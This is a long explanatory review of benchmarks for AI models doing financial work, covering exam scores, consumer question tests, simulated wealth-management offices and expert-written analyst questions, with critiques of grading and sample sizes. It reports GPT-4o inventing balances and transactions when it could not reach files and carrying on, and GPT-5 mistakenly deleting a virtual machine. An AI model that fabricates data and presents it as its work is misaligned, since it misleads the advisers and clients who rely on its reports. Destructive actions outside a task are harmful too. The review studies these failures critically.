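According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, earlier studies had found that models passed the first two levels of the CFA exam easily but struggled with the third. Researchers from NYU Stern and the company GoodFin then tested newer models on Level III. The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam* reports that several did well on both parts. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 79.1% overall, above the researchers' estimated pass mark of 63%. Of the people who sat the exam that February, 49% passed.

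*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), by Patel and colleagues, later reported even higher scores. It used 980 questions from mock exams at all three levels, and most of the models passed every level. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I and 92.0% on the written part of Level III, so written answers alone are no longer an obstacle.

An adviser has to find out a client's circumstances and check them, but exam questions don't test this. A Level III case states the client's age, assets, aims and constraints, and the candidate can assume that these facts are true and that nothing important is missing. The GoodFin and NYU researchers recommended treating current models as "assistive tools rather than autonomous decisionmakers" in finance.

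### Questions that consumers ask

Two British organisations based their tests on the public's questions instead of a syllabus. One of them, the financial technology firm Saturn, published *Artificial Authority* in September 2026. Its staff put 121 questions to 18 models, including free and paid-for versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The questions covered subjects such as pensions, tax, debt, student loans and mortgages, and each model answered every question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers.

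*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that 17 current models failed 57% of the time on average, a figure that excludes one retired model. The failure rate was 88% on hard questions, which combined several interacting tax rules with precise figures, and 46% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones.

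Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a pension tax mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge. Claude also invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Other answers told people in debt to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first. That is sensible for someone who is up to date with their bills, but someone behind on rent or council tax who followed it could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

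The 57% failure rate depends heavily on the grading rule. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that the graders required. Suppose a model gets each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then passes 53% of questions with six required points (0.9⁶), 43% of those with eight and 12% of those with twenty. The 90% and the point counts are invented, but the results are close to Saturn's actual pass rates of 54% on easy questions, 43% overall and 12% on hard ones. A low pass rate can therefore occur even when answers are mostly correct, though this example doesn't show that the models got 90% of the points right.

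The breakdown of failures supports the same conclusion. Answers that were incomplete in some general way made up 37.1% of failures, and those that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up another 18.4%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated rules for 2.3%. If each failed answer counts in only one category, about 43 of every 100 answers passed, 32 failed because something was missing and 25 failed for other reasons. Saying that the answers were wrong 57% of the time therefore overstates the result, although an omission can do as much damage as a false statement if the answer leaves out the warning about the tax charge.

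Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it supplies AI to more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots to answer the public's questions. Baxter (2026), in *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*, reported that Saturn planned to launch a new product for advisers in September, the month the study came out. Origin has the opposite interest, since it sells an AI adviser to the public. These interests don't make the figures false, but each company chose a test that suited its business.

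The consumer organisation Which? ran a smaller test with more forgiving scoring. It put 15 common questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. Its experts gave each answer up to 20 marks for each of five qualities: accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini scored highest overall with 68%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity each scored 60%. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% to Gemini's 67%. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were right.

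The tools did best on questions with a settled answer that is easy to find online, such as how equity release works. They did badly on current savings rates, and ChatGPT recommended an account that did not exist. Which? also asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage without giving an income, a type of question that exams leave out. All five tools asked about salary, but only three also asked about the deposit.

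Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the scores, since an eight-point gap between two tools on 15 questions is weak evidence that one is better, but it matters less for the individual errors. In the podcast interview *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), the journalist who ran the test argues that there is great scope for harm even if only one user in 20 gets answers like these. The test shows that such errors happen, but not whether they affect one user in 20 or one in 200.

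### How 98% right and 57% wrong can both be true

| | Origin | Saturn | Which? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,000 in the style of the CFP exam | 121 on household finance | 15 common searches |
| Country | US | UK | UK |
| Answers | Presumably multiple choice, like the exam | Written | Written |
| Incomplete answers | Hardly possible | Fail | Lose some marks |
| Systems | Its own product and leading models of 2025 | 17 free and paid-for models | Five free tools |
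| Main result | 98.3% for its own product | 43% on average | 60–68% |

The two headline figures describe different systems. Origin's 98.3% is the score of one product, which Saturn did not test, and Saturn's 57% is an average that includes weak free models. Two models from the same line allow a closer comparison. Claude 4 Opus scored 91.4% in Origin's test, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of Saturn's questions. That gap is about 30 points, smaller than the one between the headline figures. A newer model is unlikely to know much less about finance than the one it replaced, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

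The answer format and the grading rule probably explain much of it. Imagine a British worker who writes: "I took some money out of my pension last year. How much can I pay in now?" A good answer has five parts:

- The usual limit is £60,000 a year.
- It falls to £10,000 for many people who have started drawing on their pension.
- Taking only tax-free cash does not trigger the lower limit.
- Paying in too much leads to a tax charge.
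- The worker may have 91 days to tell their other pension providers.

Suppose a chatbot gives the first four items but omits the deadline. It would score 0% under an all-or-nothing rule like Saturn's, while a grader who gives partial credit might award 80%. With the same knowledge, it would score 100% on an exam question that stated what kind of withdrawal the worker made and offered four amounts to choose from.

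Saturn's breakdown gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the graders had passed every answer whose only fault was an omission, the average pass rate would have risen from 43% to about 75%. The five general-purpose models for which Origin published scores averaged 91%. So the treatment of incomplete answers could account for about 32 of the 48 points between the two averages. Passing all of these answers would be too lenient, though, because some of the omissions were serious.

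Saturn's overall failure rate depends on its mix of easy and hard questions, and a different mix could have produced a rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. But difficulty probably doesn't explain why the models passed only 54% of the easiest questions, far below their scores on a professional exam. Questions on general financial literacy are unlikely to be harder than exam questions on estate planning. A stricter standard for a complete answer is a more plausible reason.

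The effect of country is harder to estimate because nobody appears to have given the same models matched sets of British and American questions. Which? found that the tools tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini, when asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, whereas British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. Models may also know American rules better, which would help them in Origin's test.

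A researcher could separate these effects at modest cost by writing a multiple-choice version and an American equivalent of each of Saturn's 121 questions, then giving all the versions, including the originals, to the same models. The researcher would grade the written answers twice, once under the all-or-nothing rule and once by the share of required points. Grading them a third time, on whether a client who followed the answer would lose money, would be the most useful to a firm or a regulator, but experts would have to judge the consequences of each omission.

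## Simulated offices with invented clients

Unlike an exam candidate, who is given all the necessary facts, an office assistant has to find them in shared files, ask colleagues for whatever is missing, and save the finished work where someone else will look for it. To test agents on this kind of work without exposing real clients' data, researchers build simulated offices and fill them with invented people.

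### TheAgentCompany

Milsom's wealth-management suite extends *TheAgentCompany*, an earlier simulation of a software start-up. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote 175 tasks for the start-up, including 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources and 12 in finance. The agent uses real open-source programs to store documents, track projects and send messages. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, who each have a name, a job and a list of responsibilities.

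In one finance task, the agent has to complete a section of the American tax form for research credits. It must find figures in two spreadsheets, follow the official instructions and ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The grader awards five points for getting all 16 answers right and three for contacting the right person. A formula then turns the points into a score:

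score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

An agent that fills in the form correctly but never messages Wong earns five of the eight points and scores 31%. If it also sends the message, it scores 100%. Xu and colleagues included this large bonus to reward finished work.

Their results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 8.6% of the tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Finance was among the weakest categories, and many models completed none of its tasks. The models did better at programming than at filling in spreadsheets, though most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers have concentrated on coding and can train on plenty of public code, while companies keep their administrative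 and financial records private.

Agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not. One agent could not find the right colleague in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Another asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and stopped without making the introduction, as if the task were complete.

Xu and colleagues did not test any people on the tasks, so it is unclear whether a competent new employee would complete 95% of them or 70%. They also warn against using the scores to judge whether a whole job is at risk of automation, because the tasks cover only part of any occupation.

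*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) appears to have the most recent scores for the full set. The researchers adapted the 175 tasks so that agents could use dedicated tools, such as a single command for sending a message, instead of clicking through web pages. GPT-5 completed 40.0% of the tasks with a browser and 44.6% when the researchers gave it the tools each task needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 31.4% to 48.0%. GPT-5 was clearly ahead with a browser, but Opus led by six tasks out of 175 with the right tools, which is close to a tie. A firm whose agent would use dedicated tools could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on the browser results.

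Faulty graders affect the scores too. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a partial rebuild of the battery in a British government collection of AI tests, describes original graders that fail correct answers over small formatting differences and others that require results the instructions never mention. Its developer ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 34 tasks and listed the results beside an older run of Claude Sonnet 4, a model of similar ability. Haiku 4.5 earned all the points on a budget task and a third of them on a payroll task. Sonnet 4 had earned about a quarter of the points on the budget task and all of them on the payroll task. The runs used different models and harnesses, so the comparison does not show what caused the differences, but it suggests that a result on any one of these tasks is weak evidence about a model.

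There appear to be no public results on all 175 tasks for the leading models of late 2026, but those models would probably do much better. Scores on APEX-Agents, a battery of simulated work for bankers, consultants and lawyers, give some idea of how fast models are improving. The best score was 24.0% when Rothman, Burstein and colleagues (2026) introduced the battery in January, and Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported 43.5% for Claude Opus 5.

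### A wealth manager's office

Milsom kept the start-up's document store, chat system and project tracker, removed the code repository and added EspoCRM, an open-source program for keeping client records. The new office has 12 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 contains only the Net Worth Snapshot. The eight tasks at Level 2 involve calculation or reconciliation, such as working out capital gains by matching each sale with the earliest remaining purchase, or comparing the beneficiaries' shares in a trust deed with those in the client database. The three tasks at Level 3 are checking whether someone's savings cover six months of expenses, arranging a meeting, and sending a summary of quarterly figures to a list of people.

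Each of the 12 tasks comes in two versions, one with brief instructions and one with exact file locations, steps and output formats. For the trust task, even the brief version names the files and the report's columns. The detailed version adds five numbered steps, an instruction to use local copies of the files, and a requirement for an extra column showing the difference between the two sets of shares.

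In the interview that helped shape these tasks, which lasted about an hour, Milsom asked the product manager at Aveni which financial jobs had potential for automation, what people in those jobs typically do and which tools they use. Someone who sells AI to financial firms will know what those firms want to automate, but may never have done an assistant's job. The first question also favours work that suits a machine. If assistants spend half their week on routine files and half on awkward phone calls, a suite based on the answer will omit the calls. Milsom does not mention having a working assistant or adviser check the tasks, whereas *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that its developers worked with 502 investment bankers.

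OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote the client files from Milsom's descriptions of what each should contain. It produced 28 files, mostly short tables, about five clients and one colleague. In pilot runs the agent could not open some of them because they used different text encodings, so Milsom converted all the files to one encoding. The new material includes only a little clutter, such as two irrelevant calendars. The start-up's old documents are still there, but they are unlikely to distract an agent looking for a client's mortgage.

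The clients exist only as files, so the agent cannot talk to them. The colleagues are chat accounts run by a language model, and the agent needs them for tasks such as getting an adviser's calendar. Xu et al. checked the 41 tasks in the original office that involve simulated colleagues and found a role-play error in only one run, caused by an ambiguous prompt. This suggests that the simulated colleagues stick to their scripts, but not that they behave like real ones, who may be away or send an outdated calendar.

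Milsom wrote new graders partly because some of the original ones gave credit for weak evidence, such as the mere existence of a file. The new graders ignore harmless differences, such as the order of rows in a table, but strictly enforce anything the instructions specify. For instance, the grader for the year-end tax report requires three named columns and exactly two decimal places in every amount.

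### The net worth task, checkpoint by checkpoint

For the client whose net worth is £367,300, the agent earns its first point by opening the two files that list the assets and liabilities. The finished snapshot does not show whether the agent did this, so the grader has to check the log of the agent's actions. Because logs can be incomplete, Milsom awards the point for reading the files on some tasks whenever the final output is correct. This is fair to an agent that did the work in an unexpected way, but it means the point is not always separate evidence that the agent read anything.

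The second point is for the correct total. This is the only part of the task that tests arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easy. In practice, it is harder to decide what belongs in the files. If the client owns the house jointly with a sister, the agent could add the listed figures correctly and still get the net worth wrong, and no checkpoint would detect the error.

The last two points are for saving the file correctly, and the file must contain the right figure. An agent that gets the total wrong loses these points as well, so one arithmetic mistake takes away three of the four points.

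GPT-4o earned two of the four points with brief instructions and all four with detailed ones. Milsom gives two explanations for the lower score that are hard to reconcile. One is that the agent failed on delivery and formatting, which would fit a score of two if it had read the files and got the total right. But Milsom also lists the task among those in which the agent could not reach the data and invented some, and an agent that used invented figures should have failed the total too. Detailed checkpoints are supposed to show where a run went wrong, but here the cause is still in some doubt, even on the simplest task.

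### What GPT-4o scored

Milsom ran GPT-4o on the 12 original finance tasks and on both versions of the 12 new ones.

| Tasks | Resolved | 95% interval | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original finance tasks | 0 of 12 | 0–24% | 8 of 54 (15%) |
| New tasks, brief instructions | 2 of 12 | 5–45% | 24 of 49 (49%) |
| New tasks, detailed instructions | 4 of 12 | 14–61% | 34 of 49 (69%) |

The new suite's figures in the last column are points, although Milsom calls all the figures in that column checkpoints. The suite has 42 separate checks, some worth two or three points.

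The dissertation gives no intervals. Those in the table come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks resolved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 of 12, the formula gives 0.248 ± 0.201, so a firm told that the agent resolves one task in six should allow for a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 45%. For 4 of 12, it gives 0.374 ± 0.236, or about 14% to 61%. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the formula treats the 12 tasks as a random sample of an assistant's work, and Milsom chose them by hand.

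Both versions used the same 12 new tasks, so comparing results task by task is better than comparing the two intervals, which overlap heavily. Two tasks went from unresolved to resolved when the instructions became more detailed, and none went the other way. If the instructions made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, both changes would favour the detailed version one time in four. The improvement is plausible, but 12 pairs are too few to establish it.

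Estimating a score near one third to within about ten points either way would require roughly 85 independent tasks. Even with 146 basic scenarios, the results of *Argo-Bench* (2026), a battery for agents that work with company data, are uncertain by about eight points either way. Its developers calculate uncertainty from the number of scenarios rather than tasks, because many tasks are reworded versions of the same scenario. By the same reasoning, Milsom's 24 task versions count as 12.

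The results for individual tasks show where the extra points came from.

| New tasks | Points available | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains and portfolio allocation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Net worth | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total assets | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Trust beneficiaries | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pension projection | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Year-end tax, tax thresholds and expense categories | 11 | 7 | 7 |
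| Emergency fund, meeting and quarterly figures | 14 | 5 | 5 |

All ten extra points came from four tasks, and one of those tasks accounted for four points. Detailed instructions made no difference on the three Level 3 tasks. The overall score of 69% combines about 83% on work with files and 36% on work that involves messages, calendars or other people. A firm that wanted an agent to prepare spreadsheets would need to look at a different score from one that wanted it to arrange meetings.

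Newer models perform unevenly across tasks too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran 28 of them on a battery of business tasks called EnterpriseOps-Gym. GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service, but 20th on tasks in the Teams category.

### Lost files, unsent messages and invented data

Most of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with finance. It often failed to get a file because it used a web address that did not exist or required a login. Sometimes it finished a calculation but used the wrong kind of upload command, so the result never reached the shared folder. In other runs it worked out the right answer but failed to send the message or close the ticket in the project tracker. Reasoning errors were less common. On the tax threshold task, for example, it counted some amounts twice or misapplied the limits of the tax bands.

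Newer models have also had trouble delivering their work. In CompanyBench, which the AI company Turing based on real businesses, models repeatedly stopped once they had the numerical answer and skipped the required messages and project updates, even when their analysis was correct.

The most worrying failure in Milsom's tests was that GPT-4o sometimes made up balances or transactions when it could not reach the real data, then carried on. An adviser who finds no snapshot in the folder will ask where it is, but may base a recommendation on a neat snapshot with the wrong savings figure.

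The scores do not reflect this difference. The total-assets task awards one point for opening three files, one for creating a file called total_assets.txt and three for putting the correct total in it. Milsom reports that the agent, when given brief instructions, never opened the source files, used invented data and earned one point. That point was probably for creating the output file. If so, an agent that stopped and told the adviser it could not open the files would have scored lower than the one that invented the data.

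A firm could fix this by deducting points for invented data and giving credit for accurately reporting failure. It would also need some tasks the agent cannot complete. Milsom's suite has none by design, since the office contains everything each task requires.

Scores based on completed tasks can also miss damage outside the task. In a separate set of cloud-computing tasks, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues saw GPT-5 mistakenly delete a virtual machine, which can't be undone. A grader that checks only the requested output would give full marks to an assistant that completed its task but also deleted another client's folder.

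### Is the suite a measure of fitness for the role?

Milsom concludes that the suite yields "meaningful measures of an LLM agent's fitness for that role", in this case a wealth manager's assistant. There is a reasonable case for this. The agent works with real software of the kind that firms use. Another researcher can restart the same office, with the same files in the same places, and test a different agent. The graders mostly check what the agent produced rather than what it says it did. Unlike an exam score, the results can show a developer what to repair, for example when an agent calculates well but cannot upload files. Finding and filing documents is also part of an assistant's job, so failing at it should lower the score.

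The comparison between the two suites adds little to this case because the tasks, files, graders and division of points all changed at once. Milsom attributes the rise from 15% to 49% of points to better measurement rather than easier tasks, but either or both could explain it. Milsom could have separated these explanations by writing new-style graders for the 12 original tasks and regrading the saved runs. If the score had then risen from 15% to around 40%, better measurement would be the likely reason.

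The local copies are a more serious problem. Milsom placed copies of the source files in the agent's workspace for both versions of the new tasks, but only the detailed instructions told the agent to read those copies and not to download the files again. With brief instructions, the agent failed most often because it could not reach the files. The detailed instructions let it avoid that problem, but an agent at a real firm would still have to log in to the client database. The graders could also accept output that the agent had saved locally if they found none in the shared services, which makes delivery easier too.

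Testing with local copies shows whether an agent can do the calculation once it has the data. But the result then applies to an agent that has someone to fetch its files, and a firm would have to count that person's time. A battery can also report results with and without the scenarios that have access problems. *EmailBench* (2026), a battery of office email tasks, gives results for all 206 of its scenarios and for the 152 that remain after screening for access problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 33.5% of the full set and 28.3% of the screened set, although one might expect the screening to raise its score.

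An adviser who has to write detailed instructions specifying every file, step and column has already done some of the assistant's thinking. A firm can write those instructions once and reuse them if the task repeats every week. But the result for brief instructions is more relevant to requests an adviser makes in passing, such as "Can you check whether the trust paperwork matches our records?", although even the brief instructions named the files.

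Milsom tested only one model, GPT-4o, so the results cannot show whether the suite distinguishes good agents from bad ones, or whether an experienced human assistant would score close to 100%. If the strict formatting rules meant that a human assistant resolved only eight of the 12 tasks, a score of four would be half the human score. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so its results are a poor guide to what a firm would get today. No results for newer models on Milsom's tasks appear to be public.

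The tasks also don't require the agent to give advice, such as judging whether an investment suits a client. The emergency fund task comes closest. The agent divides savings by monthly expenses and reports a pass if the savings cover at least six months. A client with £18,500 in savings and expenses of £2,500 a month would pass with a ratio of 7.4. An adviser would also want to know whether the client's job is secure and whether the savings are already committed to something else, such as building work. This gap was deliberate, and Milsom's own claim is about assistants. The gap is under-representation only if someone uses the score to support a claim about advising.

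According to *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers in long conversations, the main difficulty in testing advice is separating its effect from that of the market.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Milsom's. The suite helps developers find faults in an agent that prepares files, and it showed that GPT-4o was not ready to do this work unsupervised. A much higher score would not show that a newer agent is ready, because the firm would still not know how it handles missing documents, real logins and clients whose records are wrong.

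### What invented clients make possible

Privacy is the most obvious reason to invent clients. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, argue that nobody can evaluate agents for business systems on customers' live data, so they wrote software that generates fictional companies. Every simulated program draws on the same list of people, accounts and other facts, which keeps each customer consistent across the sales database, the support tickets and the chat. The software then calculates each expected answer from the finished records.

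The second advantage is that the tester can know the exact answers, because an invented client has only the debts that someone put there. The tester can also change one detail at a time, for example by raising the snapshot client's car loan from £7,200 to £72,000 and checking that the agent's figure falls from £367,300 to £302,500. Two real clients who differ only in their car loans would be very hard to find. And because nobody's privacy is at stake, the developer can publish the whole office for others to rerun and criticise.

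### What they leave out

Real files contain problems that nobody planned. A pension statement may be 14 months old, the value of the house may be the client's guess, and the mortgage may be in joint names with a former spouse. For such a client, the agent may be right to ask a question rather than give a number. An invented client has only the problems that the author thought of, and an author who wants a clear answer key has a reason to leave out ambiguous ones. As a small example, Milsom converted every file to one text encoding. This was sensible for a test of calculation, but it removed a difficulty that the agent had run into and that real offices also have.

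Some developers now deliberately make their test data messy. *WinSyn* (2026) describes software that generates workplace emails about projects lasting several months, with up to 25 employees. The software makes information ambiguous and scatters it across messages, so no single email contains the whole answer. Average scores stayed below 80% on every dataset. These emails resemble an adviser's inbox more than a folder with two clean tables does, but a program generates the confusion, and nobody knows whether its kinds and proportions match those in real inboxes.

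Records that look real also may not pose the same difficulties as real ones. Gruenbaum and colleagues raised the average realism score of 23 generated companies from 61.8 to 97.0, and by the end no records were flagged as synthetic. This rules out obvious giveaways, such as customers with implausible names, but doesn't show that an agent makes as many mistakes on these records as on real ones. For example, a generated bank statement can look realistic but lack the unexplained monthly transfer that would lead a human assistant to ask about a second household.

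Files that a language model wrote may also be unusually easy for another to read, since both have learned similar ways of labelling and arranging information. An OpenAI model wrote Milsom's client files, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, worked on them. Whether this helped GPT-4o is unknown, but a tester could check by having people write half the files.

Simulated people are harder to get right than simulated files. In *MatrAIx* (2026), three language models played identical groups of about 1,000 invented people choosing a subscription to Notion, an office program. The share who chose a paid plan was 23.2% when Claude Opus 4.8 played them, 75.8% with GPT-5.5 and 93.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The people had the same descriptions each time, so the differences came from the models. If a battery used simulated clients to test whether an agent can uncover a hidden debt, the result could depend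 just as heavily on which model played the clients. A client who mentions the debt at the first polite question makes every agent look skilful. Testers can at least repeat the test with several models as the client, and distrust any ranking of agents that changes with the model.

Designers of simulated offices also tend to decide in advance what the user wants. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) criticises earlier financial batteries for fixing the request at the start of each session. Clients often begin with a vague request and change it once they see the first figures. An adviser who asks for a net worth snapshot may want to know whether the client can afford to retire at 60, and a good assistant might notice that the snapshot alone is not enough to work that out.

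### Comparing invented offices with real ones

No published study appears to have compared real and invented office tasks directly by giving the same agents matched sets of both. The nearest substitutes are batteries built from real work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) describes 852 tasks that its developers derived from employees' sessions with AI agents at one company. The sessions contain internal documents, so the developers cannot release the full dataset, and outsiders cannot check the graders as Inspect Evals did for TheAgentCompany. The results may not apply to other companies. The tasks also come from people who had already decided to use an agent, so they presumably leave out work that nobody at the company thought an agent could do.

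Scores from batteries like this cannot be compared directly with Milsom's, because the tasks, models and graders all differ. A firm could make a fairer comparison privately by taking 100 client files, with the clients' permission, and having staff build an invented twin of each one, with the same kinds of assets and debts but clean and complete records. The same agent would then prepare a snapshot for all 200 clients, and reviewers who did not know its scores on the twins would check the snapshots of the real clients by hand. If the agent got 95 of the invented clients right and 80 of the real ones, the firm would have a first estimate of how far a score from an imitation office overstates performance on its own files. It could also see which features of the real files caused the extra errors and add them to the imitation.

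## Professional tasks written and graded by experts

A developer can ask people who do a job to write tasks from it, along with the answers they would accept, instead of building an imitation office. Other experts, or a model judge working from the experts' notes, then grade what an agent produces. This adds professional judgement that an imitation office's generated files can't supply, but some of that judgement is lost when the developer turns it into a score.

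### Analysts' questions about company filings

The Finance Agent Benchmark (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tests the work of analysts rather than advisers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, built it with a researcher from Stanford.

Finance professionals with at least two or three years' experience at large investment banks wrote 537 questions that an agent could answer from public filings and the open internet. For each question, the expert supplied the source documents, the answer and the steps from one to the other, and a different expert checked the work. The easiest questions require finding a single figure, such as Salesforce's revenue in one quarter. One of the hard questions is how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its annual earnings. Just over half of the questions (282) are in categories labeled easy.

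The agent can search the web and the SEC's database of filings, save documents and look things up in them. Its instructions forbid it from interacting with the user.

GPT-4o turned each expert's answer into a list of checks, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. One question asks how the gross profit per unit of Carvana, a used-car seller, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert answered that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, and gave two reasons. This became five checks:

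- the 2019 figure
- the 2024 figure
- the growth rate
- better operating and technology efficiency as a cause
- new products, such as loan fees, as a cause

A model judge checks for each point separately, then checks whether anything in the agent's answer contradicts the expert's. An agent that states all five points but elsewhere puts the growth rate at 15% fails this contradiction check. Bigeard and colleagues added it because a judge can usually spot a conflict between two texts more reliably than it can confirm that they agree on everything.

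The Carvana question asks only how the figure changed, but two of its five checks are about causes. The benchmark requires an answer to pass every check, so an agent that gets every number right but attributes the rise to a different cause could get no credit for the question. An expert might consider the same answer incomplete, or might find its explanation reasonable.

OpenAI's o3 came first in 2025, scoring 46.8% with the nine question categories weighted equally. With every question weighted equally, o3 scored 51.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, scored 52.0%. Neither model's lead is large enough to show which was better.

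The researchers also timed the experts, who took 16.8 minutes per question at a cost of $25.66, compared with 3.1 minutes and $3.79 for o3. They conclude that there is a substantial gap between AI and human experts, but they don't report how many questions a human expert would get right. The experts' answers are the answer key, so those experts would score 100% by definition. A second group of analysts, working without the key, might have scored 90% or 65%. During review, a second expert corrected or removed faulty questions. The number of corrections could have given a hint of how often experts make mistakes, but the researchers don't report it.

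Models' scores on one part of the question set correlated at 0.98 with their scores on the rest. This is good evidence that the scores would hold for similar questions, but not that they would carry over to an analyst's job.

### What each new version did to the scores

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) describes how the company revised the benchmark at the beginning of 2026. Finance experts from outside firms rechecked the data. The revision replaced many phrases such as "current year" with fixed dates, although the instructions had already told the agent which date to assume. The harness got a different search tool, and GPT-5.2 became the judge, grading each answer three times and keeping the most common verdict. By May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%. Developers had started to quote scores on the benchmark when launching models, as Anthropic did in *Advancing finance with Claude Opus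 4.6*.

Version 2 is harder and has 927 questions. The published results come from 450 of these, which stay private. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), answers now have to connect information from more documents, meet tighter limits on rounding and include points that a skilled analyst would mention without being asked. Each model attempts every question three times, and a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) grades the answers.

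Some of the checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. Suppose a question has one dealbreaker worth four points and three smaller checks worth two points each. An agent that misses one smaller check scores 80%, but an agent that misses only the dealbreaker scores zero instead of 60%. This is a sensible way to grade analysis, since a good discussion of the wrong revenue figure has little value.

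Vals AI calls this score partial credit and also reports an all-pass score, which counts an answer only if it passes every check. At the end of August 2026 the best partial-credit score was 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that sells AI research tools. By 29 October it had risen to 65.40%, and the best all-pass score was 55.79%.

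The all-pass score is closer to what a firm needs to know if it wants to use the answers unchecked. Even with the best agent, about 44 answers in 100 had something missing or wrong. But all-pass scores are more sensitive to mistakes by the judges. If the judges wrongly fail 1% of the checks that an answer meets, a perfect answer with ten checks has about a 10% chance of failing.

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2 and is one of several professional benchmarks averaged in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on version 2.1 in late November, 69.5%, assuming the index lists its two finance benchmarks in the same order as its formula does. Several models have scores on two versions.

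| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 51.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.5% | 60.4% |

Opus 4.7 lost 13 points when the test moved to version 2, which is easy to allow for because version 2 is known to be harder. The change from version 2 to 2.1 is more difficult to allow for because it affected models differently. Gemini 4 Argon led Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on version 2 but is level with it on version 2.1. A firm that chose Argon in October because of its lead would not have had that reason in November, although both models were presumably unchanged.

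GPT-6 Astra's result is also odd. It came 34th of 81 models on version 2, more than four points behind GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs 10 cents per question compared with Astra's $6.82. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so the model is unlikely to have trouble with the arithmetic in a company's accounts. It may leave out details that the graders expect, or follow different conventions for rounding and defining terms. If a firm could fix this with two lines in the instructions, the low rank is mostly irrelevant to Astra's fitness for the job. If Astra can't tell which details an analyst would mention, the low rank reflects a weakness that matters for the job. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but someone with access to the failed answers could find out in an afternoon.

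As in Milsom's suite, the scores behind the average vary widely between kinds of work. On version 2, the best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings reports and 34.5% for financial modelling, which includes estimating what a company is worth. None of the nine categories involves a client.

### When a question has only one right answer

Vals AI requires each question to have a single correct answer, with "no room for competing interpretations". This makes grading more reliable. If the answer is a number that follows from the filings, two competent graders should give the same mark, and a model judge should give the same mark each time. The company can grade thousands of answers without calling back its experts.

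To meet this requirement, the question writer has to make most of the judgements in advance. One modelling question is whether the fashion company Ralph Lauren could justify buying its struggling rival Capri, given stated assumptions about cost savings, margins and valuation. The remaining work is mainly calculation, whereas people at a bank would spend much of their time arguing about the assumptions.

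Even questions about plain facts can have more than one reasonable answer. In one published example, the agent has to say whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer. American health insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, generally 80% or 85% depending on the type of plan, and give money back if they spend less.

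The sample answer divides Centene's medical costs by its premiums:

- 2025: $157,702 million ÷ $171,556 million = 91.92%
- 2020: $86,264 million ÷ $100,055 million = 86.22%

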